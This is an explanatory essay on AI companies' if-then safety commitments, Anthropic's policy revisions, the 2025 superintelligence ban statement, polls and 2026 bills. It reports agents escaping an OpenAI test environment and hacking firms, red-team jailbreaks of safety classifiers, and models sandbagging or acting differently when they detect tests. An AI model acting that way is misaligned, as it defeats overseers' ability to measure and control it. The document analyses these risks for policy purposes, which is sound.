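Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 required stronger defenses against misuse and theft once a model could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what protections models several generations away would need.

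OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with frameworks of their own. As of 2024, OpenAI's framework rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. With protections in place, a model had to rate medium or below to be released, and high or below to be developed further. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was looser. It named "critical capability levels" but let the company choose protections case by case. If a model reached a warning level before its protections were ready, Google DeepMind could pause work or adopt additional measures, such as more precise tests.

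By early 2026, according to GovAI, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted frameworks of this kind, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them in writing laws. The laws require large developers to write and publish a framework but leave most of its content to the company. Karnofsky has since observed that no legislature has come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions.

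From the beginning, the drafters worried that a careful company would stop while a careless one overtook it. METR's original proposal therefore let a company continue development if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using this exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI's April 2025 revision likewise lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

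Anthropic has revised its policy more often than it has met a trigger:

| Date | Version | Main changes to triggers, protections and pausing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Promises to pause if protections are not ready |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Stops treating autonomous replication as a trigger; widens the exception for rivals' conduct |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds a trigger for helping state weapons programs; splits the AI research trigger in two |
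| May 2025 | 2.2 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Drops the promise to pause; merges the AI research triggers into one, at the higher level |
| April–July 2026 | 3.1 to 3.4 | Redefines the triggers for AI research and novel weapons; confirms that the company may still choose to pause |

### What happened as models neared the triggers

Anthropic removed one trigger before any model clearly met it. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have required stronger protections. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered called for ASL-3. That judgment may well have been right, but the change also meant that the company would not have to put the stronger protections in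 place when a model reached that level.

The weapons trigger led Anthropic to switch on ASL-3 protections for the relevant models in May 2025. The company had not established that any of them had crossed the threshold, but it acted because it could no longer make a good case that they had not. The most important protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. The company also put much of its security effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, to make the model weights harder to steal.

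The fullest inside account of this work is Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post published when version 3 came out. Karnofsky credits the policy with a resistance to jailbreaks that Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved. The classifiers needed help from teams across the company that had other priorities, and they annoyed customers by sometimes blocking harmless requests. The publicly stated requirement got those teams to cooperate. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

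Critics commenting on his post doubted that the safeguards offered much protection. One estimated that a determined attacker could get past any model's safeguards in about ten hours, far less time than building a weapon would take. Others replied that the commenter's example involved a chemical weapon, which the classifiers did not cover at the time. A person whose team had tested the biological safeguards reported that the team had found a way through after roughly 40 hours of work, and that the hole was later patched. It therefore seems that a serious group could get past the classifiers, though they would stop many casual users.

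In May 2025, the commitment stopped Anthropic from offering those models without filters. But Anthropic describes the burden on its operations as "reasonable", and its list of the policy's successes includes no delayed release or halted training run. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May, had also made the requirement easier to meet, because ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users with unguarded access, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to provide this than theft by an employee. The argument is sensible, but it is hard to know how much the approaching deadline influenced the change.

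The next trigger concerned AI research. Anthropic had promised to write a detailed case showing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own once the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later version 3 removed the trigger, leaving only the more demanding one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

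The clearest case of a company stopping work near a trigger is OpenAI's halt to frontier training in August 2026. The trigger was the critical rating for cyberattacks. Under the 2024 wording of its framework, OpenAI could not further develop a model that was still rated critical after protections were added. But another model's escape had also given the company a reason to stop.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

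Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic used this description until February 2026. Version 3 separated what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stronger protections became industry recommendations, including security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic promises to promote these measures but does not promise to adopt them alone.

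Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding public goals, such as keeping and analyzing central records of all critical AI development work, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company assesses the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead with them. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

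In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those past the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them.

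In the terms of the earlier model, Anthropic has retained the promise for cases where the loss *L* is smallest. A company that is well ahead can wait without being overtaken, and one whose rivals are all being careful loses less by being careful too. The appendix does not cover a close race against careless rivals, which Anthropic thinks is likely. Anthropic could still pause in that case, as the policy has said since April, but it has not promised to.

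The company gives several reasons for the change:

- **Collective action.** If one developer stops and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research.
- **Ambiguous results.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. Its models came close to thresholds without clearly passing them, so it never had a convincing alarm to raise.
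- **Politics.** Governments moved slowly and turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- **Feasibility.** RAND, a research organization, had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds a reason from inside the company. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anyone who declared that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore do the company severe damage. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities. He does not think the company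 gave in to that pressure, but he did not want to keep working under those conditions.

This is unusually direct evidence of a weakness in conditional promises when the company that made them also judges whether the condition is met. The more the company would lose if the condition were met, the more reason it has to conclude that it hasn't been. Lowering that penalty, as Anthropic did, makes an honest finding easier. Using an outside judge would also do this, while keeping the penalty in place.

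*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal for frontier developers, also addresses the collective action argument. If one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that company would pause certain research and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would then study the capability and put precautions in place before resuming. No company would fall behind if all of them took part, but Karnofsky doubts that they would. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he does not consider AI development a prisoner's dilemma.

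GovAI's reviewers first reacted rather negatively to version 3 but came to approve of it on balance. They reasoned that a company that can't deliver the protections it promised may stop and fall behind, invoke its exception and go ahead, or openly drop the promise. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they also warned that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the new reporting, and that Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, for instance by committing to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

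### The dispute on LessWrong

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus to the mast, and that he should hold the company to the thresholds. He had also argued for years that no AI company could keep its weights safe from a state while working fast, and he recalled employees dismissing him as ignorant about security. He therefore considered version 3 a broken promise. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, made the same charge and added that many people had relied on the promises in important decisions.

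Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier comments Habryka had quoted, replied that he had only been explaining what the policy's text required, and that the text had been clear. He agreed that the original plan depended on governments turning company policies into law, which now looked extremely unlikely. Habryka compared the situation to a website that promises never to share private messages, changes its privacy policy a week later, and shares them. The wording may have permitted the change, but people who ask what a company has committed to want to know what it will do.

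Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. But he denies that a voluntary pause was ever a core aim of such policies. He had hoped they would push companies to build protections, give regulators tested practices to copy, and create agreement about the risks. One commenter pointed out that his 2024 paper promised delay whenever protections were missing, in a sentence that didn't mention rivals. Others noted that the same paper later recommended an escape clause. Both readings are fair, but the promise to delay was much easier to find than the exception.

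Karnofsky and Habryka also disagreed about whether conditional promises had been the right thing to work on. Habryka argued that people worried about AI had put most of their talent and money into tests and if-then policies when they should have pressed governments to slow AI directly, through liability for harm or limits on new data centers. He concluded, "If-then commitments are dead. There are no ifs, there are also no thens." Karnofsky replied that campaigns for an immediate pause had a worse record. Companies now test for dangerous capabilities and add protections, and California and the European Union have written parts of that practice into law, whereas he had seen almost no political appetite for slowing AI immediately.

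He added that a global pause in 2023 would have been a mistake even if governments had agreed to one. It would have prevented almost no more catastrophic risk than a pause at about the point where Anthropic's original policy implied one, since the models of 2023 were not capable enough to cause much. It would also have denied researchers many opportunities to study how to make AI safe, and the world a chance to learn about the technology. This is a strong argument for a trigger over a fixed date. It is compatible with his having led the removal of the promise to pause at that trigger, because there he objects to a company pausing alone, and here he compares two pauses that would cover everyone.

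Habryka answered that he had never thought a short pause in 2023 would be useful in itself, but that he would have supported one because it would have made later pauses much more likely. He thinks the best time to stop would be when AI reaches roughly the capabilities he expects in early 2027, but that governments cannot arrange a worldwide halt within a year, so campaigners have to ask for one well before it is needed. If he is right about the lead time, a commitment that takes effect only when the danger is visible would come too late for any measure that requires a treaty.

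### Conditions that models have already met

Some critics think that a reasonable set of triggers would have stopped development already. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short post on the same forum, imagines someone in 2020 calling for a pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behavior, broke out of containment in a toy example, or displayed some ability to act as an agent. Models have since done all of these things, or come close. The post concludes that companies should act as though they had made those commitments, and pause until safety researchers agree on protections and companies put them in place. On this view, whether a model has definitely met a condition matters little, because companies should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

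The post addresses a real weakness. People get used to each new ability as it arrives, and a company that writes its triggers late will tend to place them just beyond what its current models can do. A real incident has also strengthened the post's example about containment. In 2026, agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and hacked real companies, which is worse than anything on the post's list of imagined events.

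An obvious objection is that anyone can list conditions that AI has met in hindsight. Nobody can say which of many possible lists a company would have signed in 2020, and a company doesn't break its word by ignoring a commitment it never made. The conditions also vary in quality. Ordinary office software now meets the condition of having some ability to act as an agent, and few people would say that this calls for a halt. Karnofsky's standard requires a trigger to have a plausible route to many billions of dollars in damage. An escape in a toy example has no such route by itself, though it may be a warning of something that does.

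Karnofsky also expected early triggers to become outdated. He wrote in 2024 that many of the tests and protections then in use might look ill-conceived after another year or two, and he asks critics to judge each revision on its merits. That year, for example, Anthropic dropped a trigger for self-copying models that it had written in advance, after deciding that the trigger was too cautious. But a company will more readily decide that a trigger is too cautious when keeping it would be expensive. Revisions have sometimes made policies stricter, as when Anthropic added a trigger for state weapons programs in 2025, but that trigger was not about to stop anything.

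Writing down a trigger and response in advance avoids the argument about hindsight. *Proposal*, another forum post, suggests that companies loudly promise that if an AI agent tries to persuade its developer to improve it further, they will pause its development for perhaps four months and audit it heavily during the pause. A misaligned model might use such persuasion to gain abilities before anyone noticed its aims. The condition is easy to recognize, though a model good at deception could avoid triggering it by not attempting the persuasion.

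### Tests, and models that notice them

Every if-then commitment depends on someone finding out that a model has met the condition, which for most dangerous capabilities requires testing. Easy tests were useful while models failed them, because failure showed that the danger was far off. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

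Testers can also underestimate a model if they don't draw out its full abilities. In a 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. It also found that tests in one area had not been designed to confirm the required safety margin, a sixfold buffer between the current model and the threshold. The company replaced that number with a more general requirement because nobody yet knew how to predict the right buffer with confidence.

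These problems get worse if the model suspects it is being tested. It could deliberately do badly on a capability test to avoid restrictions, or behave well on a test of its behavior only because it thought it was being watched. In either case, the trigger would not be met and the protections would stay off.

A model can suspect it is being tested without acting differently, so suspicion alone does not show that it is hiding anything. But if it suspects nearly every test, testers have very few observations of how it acts when it does not suspect one.

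Suppose, for example, that a model suspects a test in 96 percent of its test runs. It misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, and then in one run out of ten. In 100 test runs, it would suspect nothing in about four, so the chance that the testers would see no misbehavior is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. They would probably conclude that the model was safe. In ordinary use, where it had less reason to be suspicious, it could misbehave up to one time in ten.

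In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on misaligned models, but will not guarantee this for a technology that may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing". The policy also warns that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, the assessors will have to consider whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

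A company can avoid this problem by defining a trigger by what happens in the world. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In the policy's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that make each unit three times as effective, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice the speed, one year would bring two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81.

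A model cannot hide a change of that size by doing badly on a test. But a trigger based on the pace of progress may not be met until the acceleration is under way, when there is less time to add protections. Anthropic also decided in July that the threshold would not be met if progress stayed steady only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Models could therefore do a very large share of the company's research, which the trigger was meant to detect, without bringing any of the stronger protections into force.

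## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

A company's promise binds only that company, and only until it changes its mind, while a ban would bind everyone. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, called for a ban on superintelligence, which nobody had built. People who agree on little else signed the one-sentence demand.

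### The wording

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". A note above the demand describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The text names no regulator or penalty and gives no way to measure consensus or buy-in. To meet the first condition, scientists would have to judge that superintelligence can be built safely and also predict that whoever builds it will do so.

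The launch press release and the statement define superintelligence differently. The release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, law and programming but had a poor long-term memory might meet that definition but not the stricter one in the statement.

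In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, which would have restricted them immediately. That May the Center for AI Safety published a much weaker letter, a single sentence saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which committed nobody to anything. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, places the 2025 statement between the two. It demands a prohibition but would let companies go on building ordinary AI.

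### Who signed and who declined

The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and almost 65,000 by the end of the month. The total later reached 71,390, so about nine tenths of the signatures came in the first ten days. That total includes 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) suspects that Ekō checked its signatures less carefully.

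The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, along with eight Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the Pope's adviser on AI and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, as did Peng Zhang, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. A company behind the leaders gives up less if everyone has to stop at the same point, which may help explain his signature.

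Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, but the institute does not name any of them among the signatories of the 2025 statement. Signing in 2023 meant agreeing that a danger deserves priority, which required nothing of their companies, whereas the 2025 statement would forbid what those companies are trying to build.

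The best-known critic was Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign." Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with him and called it a "Stop AI" letter. The administration was already hostile to such warnings. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that its AI czar, David Sacks, had attacked an Anthropic executive the week before for warning about AI's risks, and had accused the company of "fear-mongering." (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

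### How Bannon and Rice came to sign the same text

Steve Bannon was Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, asked many of the first signatories why they had signed and described their answers in a debate with Ball on Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Superintelligence*. Military and security figures worried about losing control of AI. Bannon feared that AI would leave American workers dependent on handouts. Conservatives who signed saw government handouts as socialism, while signatories on the left disliked the idea of a few people in San Francisco holding so much power. Religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity.

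People with these different worries would want different laws. A secure government laboratory might satisfy someone afraid of losing control, but it would alarm someone afraid of concentrated power and do nothing for workers. The institute left out who may do the research and who enforces the ban, so each signatory could imagine a version they liked. A text that specified either would have lost some of these signatures.

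In March 2026 Bannon and Rice both signed the institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, which is longer than the one-sentence call for a ban. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) presents the declaration as a set of shared principles for conservatives and progressives. According to AI Productivity's *Pro-Human AI Declaration Unites Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Against AI Monopolies*, it asks for mandatory shutdown mechanisms in advanced AI and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause harm. So detail does not always break up a coalition. But neither Bannon nor Rice runs an AI company, so these measures would burden them as little as the original ban.

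### What the polls measured

Along with the statement, the Future of Life Institute published a poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, pollsters gave 2,000 American adults short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and then questioned them. Some 64 percent said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted developers to go ahead "as quickly as possible".

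Transformer splits the 64 percent into 34 percent who would allow superhuman AI once it is safe and 30 percent who would never allow it. The press release describes the whole group as wanting to wait for scientific agreement, although almost half of them gave the stricter answer. Tegmark subtracted the 5 percent from 100 and said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure counts the 31 percent who chose neither the fastest option nor a ban as opponents of a race.

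A year later, in September 2026, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 64 percent thought it too fast, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) adds that 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent too slow. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found 63 percent in February. These polls came from organizations with no stake in the campaign, so they are good evidence that Americans are uneasy. They are much weaker evidence of support for a ban, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and want only help for workers who lose their jobs. The match between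 the two figures of 64 percent is therefore a coincidence.

None of these polls included a question about what people would give up. In the institute's poll, 64 percent also supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, which would restrict far more than a ban on superintelligence. If respondents had been weighing what they would lose, one would expect the pause to get less support than the ban. A Fox News poll came closer to posing a trade-off. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to managing risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But voters could still choose the careful approach without being told what they might lose by it.

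In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most said the same about growing the economy, about half about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. People can hold all four views until a law forces them to choose. A better test would measure how many of the 64 percent would still support the ban if it meant, for example, a smaller retirement fund or a cancer drug arriving ten years late.

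### For whom the ban is cheap

Users would keep the AI tools they have. Tegmark wants more of what he calls controllable tools, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He would rather have superintelligence safely in 20 years than hurriedly in three. If superintelligence would have been safe sooner, users would go without whatever it could have invented in the meantime. They would hardly notice, because people don't miss things like medicines that were never invented.

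The ban would require the leading developers to give up their main goal, since according to the statement's note, many of them aim to build superintelligence within a decade. But it would also apply to their rivals, which may be why some of their researchers signed even though their chief executives did not.

The ban should also be easy for sceptics about superintelligence to accept, but thezvi points out that the statement's loudest critics mostly don't expect superintelligence within the next few years. They object because they don't expect a reasonable version of the ban. Ball predicted that in practice the government would leave GPT-5 alone, allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7 because it had become too scary. He imagined a model that had solved the open problems in mathematics, sped up AI research, and outdid every human at legal reasoning and programming. He expected such a model by about 2030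 and saw no reason it had to be dangerous, but a loosely written law would ban it.

### The argument over banning unbuilt technology

Ball objected that a statute has to say what it forbids, and that nobody can define superintelligence without also covering systems that people want. Tegmark replied that campaigners called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". He argued that public agreement comes first and gives experts a reason to work out the details, so the statement was deliberately vague. Ball answered that child labor is far easier to regulate.

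In the podcast debate, Tegmark went further and said that a law need not define superintelligence. Governments could regulate AI as they regulate medicines, by making each developer show independent experts that its system's harms are acceptably small. The developer of a very powerful system would have to show that it could keep the system under control. Ball doubted that anyone could show this. Aviation regulators check a plane's parts against known standards, but no such standards exist for a general-purpose AI system. He also expected groups whose jobs or profits were at risk to use the regulator to block useful models. He said he wouldn't worry about a law that only had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he thought the court would allow the models.

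Tegmark's reply solves the problem of definition but makes the limit harder for developers to accept. Every powerful model, including the next one, would need approval, so the limit would burden frontier developers immediately. He would keep the requirements light for less dangerous systems, but that helps other companies more than it helps frontier developers.

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argued in June 2026 that a ban is premature, and compared it to banning jet engines in 1920. Both sides can use the comparison. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so almost nobody would have had to give anything up for nearly two decades under a 1920 ban. After that, people would have had to give up a great deal if governments had kept it. Engineers also made jets safe by building them, flying them and studying the crashes, which they could not have done under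 a ban.

Tegmark accepts that this is how people learned to manage fire and cars. Seat belts and speed limits came after many deaths, which society could absorb while it learned. He thinks the method fails once a single mistake can be irreversible. The law bans people from buying hydrogen bombs instead of relying on lawsuits after the damage, and he considers superintelligence more dangerous than a hydrogen bomb. The two men disagree so much about the size of *h*, the harm avoided, that a better definition would not bring them to agree. Asked for the chance that AI takes over and kills people on a catastrophic scale, Ball said about 0.01 percent, though he later said he had made the number up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if companies may release superintelligence without any approval.

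Ball makes a stronger version of the prematurity argument. He says researchers can learn whether superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of it and studying them under tight constraints. Under a ban, he argues, only an officially approved group could do that, and it would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. thezvi concedes that nobody will ever *prove* a superintelligence safe, but thinks developers could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most technologies. Researchers could still learn a great deal from powerful models short of superintelligence, but only if the ban allows companies to build them.

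It is hard to draw the line close to superintelligence, because a developer may cross it without anyone knowing until it is too late. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, and testing it afterwards is less reliable if the model can recognize tests. thezvi reads the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. That reading answers the objection, but it makes the ban apply to existing training runs and research instead of a machine nobody has built.

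The conditions for lifting the ban may never be met. A reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever had both a scientific consensus behind it and strong public support. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply called for a permanent ban. His objection was to the phrase about safety, because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he had assumed the conditions were meant to win over people like Ball. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who also signed, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

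The poll suggests that the public condition is hard but possible to meet. If 30 percent of Americans would never accept superhuman AI, the other 70 percent might. The scientific condition is less likely to be met, because a fairly small group of dissenting experts could deny that a broad consensus exists. Supporters can reasonably answer that if experts still disagree about whether a machine might kill everyone, it is too early to build it. That answer is persuasive to anyone who thinks the danger is substantial, but for someone who shares Ball's estimate, it means giving up an enormous benefit for as long as a minority remains worried.

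### What a working prohibition must restrict first

The most detailed design for such a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have long warned that superintelligence would cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to describe what the 2025 statement would require in practice, and presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Almost all of the proposed agreement's restrictions apply to things that already exist.

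The United States and China would have to agree first and then bring in other countries. By the paper's estimate, if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two governments would lead a council that could change the rules quickly. They would offer other countries benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on those that refused to join.

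The coalition would then forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low, below what some existing models used, because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce something dangerous. Companies could keep using their existing models, but in many cases they could not train new ones on the same scale. Smaller runs would need approval and monitoring, and the smallest would need neither.

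To enforce this, governments would have to know where AI chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, while inspectors tracked new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect any university or small firm with a modest cluster, as well as the frontier companies. At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

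Limits on chips would not be enough, because better methods let developers do more with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, and a cluster of 16 chips, which nobody would monitor, could do what takes 3,888 chips today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought roughly two years' worth of improvement at once.

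The coalition would therefore also restrict research on more capable general AI and on anything that would make cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it could work here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that approved training runs used only approved methods. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue.

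If a country openly defied the agreement, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, then could escalate to disrupting its project in other ways. The restrictions might last for decades. Before lifting them, governments might want years of unbroken success in AI safety research, expert agreement on how to control superintelligence, and a single, internationally monitored project to take over developing it. They might also want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power, so the paper's conditions could be even harder to meet than those in the statement.

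Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 percent chance of extinction is intolerable, and because they expect superintelligence itself to concentrate power far more than the agreement would. Ball's fear of an unchecked global authority therefore has some basis, though under the paper's plan rival governments would do much of the checking by watching each other.

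A ban on an unbuilt machine is thus much harder to put into practice than to declare. Scher and colleagues say there is no political will for the full agreement, and they suggest starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency between governments. But they also want the halt to begin before AI can do much of the work of AI research. Once such models exist, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how companies train new ones, which would be far more intrusive. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so that point may not be far off.

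## The 2026 bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, lawmakers in Washington and London proposed bills to turn the 2025 statement's call for a prohibition into law. The statement could leave its terms vague because it was not legally binding, but a criminal law must define what it prohibits. The American bill's definition would probably outlaw products already on sale.

### What the American bill would do

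Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders' announcement cited the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer. More than a thousand of them hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

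The bill would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing one to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It adds a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and would have the department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

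Under the Sanders bill, a system counts as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). The 2025 statement set a much higher bar, describing AI that significantly outperforms *all* humans on *essentially all* tasks. The sponsors' early summary set a lower bar than the bill, covering any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An AI that did ordinary office work about as well as office workers might have met that definition.

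Even the later wording leaves a court to decide which humans to compare a model with and on which tasks. Suppose an expert witness tests a model on 100 cognitive tasks, and it beats a typical adult on 80, the best human specialist on 30, and every human by a wide margin on 10. It would not be superintelligent by the 2025 statement's standard. Under the bill, it would be illegal if "human cognitive performance" means a typical adult's, but legal if it means the best specialist's. The choice of tasks also matters, because current models do far better at work they can do in writing than at tasks like running a kitchen.

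The part about disempowering humanity is even harder to apply. No one can directly test whether a machine could overthrow a government, so the department would have to infer it from lesser abilities, and experts already disagree widely about what those abilities imply.

### A pause that starts at once

The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to a summary of the bill that Stan describes. GPT-4 took about twice that in 2023, by outside estimates, so the threshold is well below what the most advanced systems of 2026 use. The pause would start immediately and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

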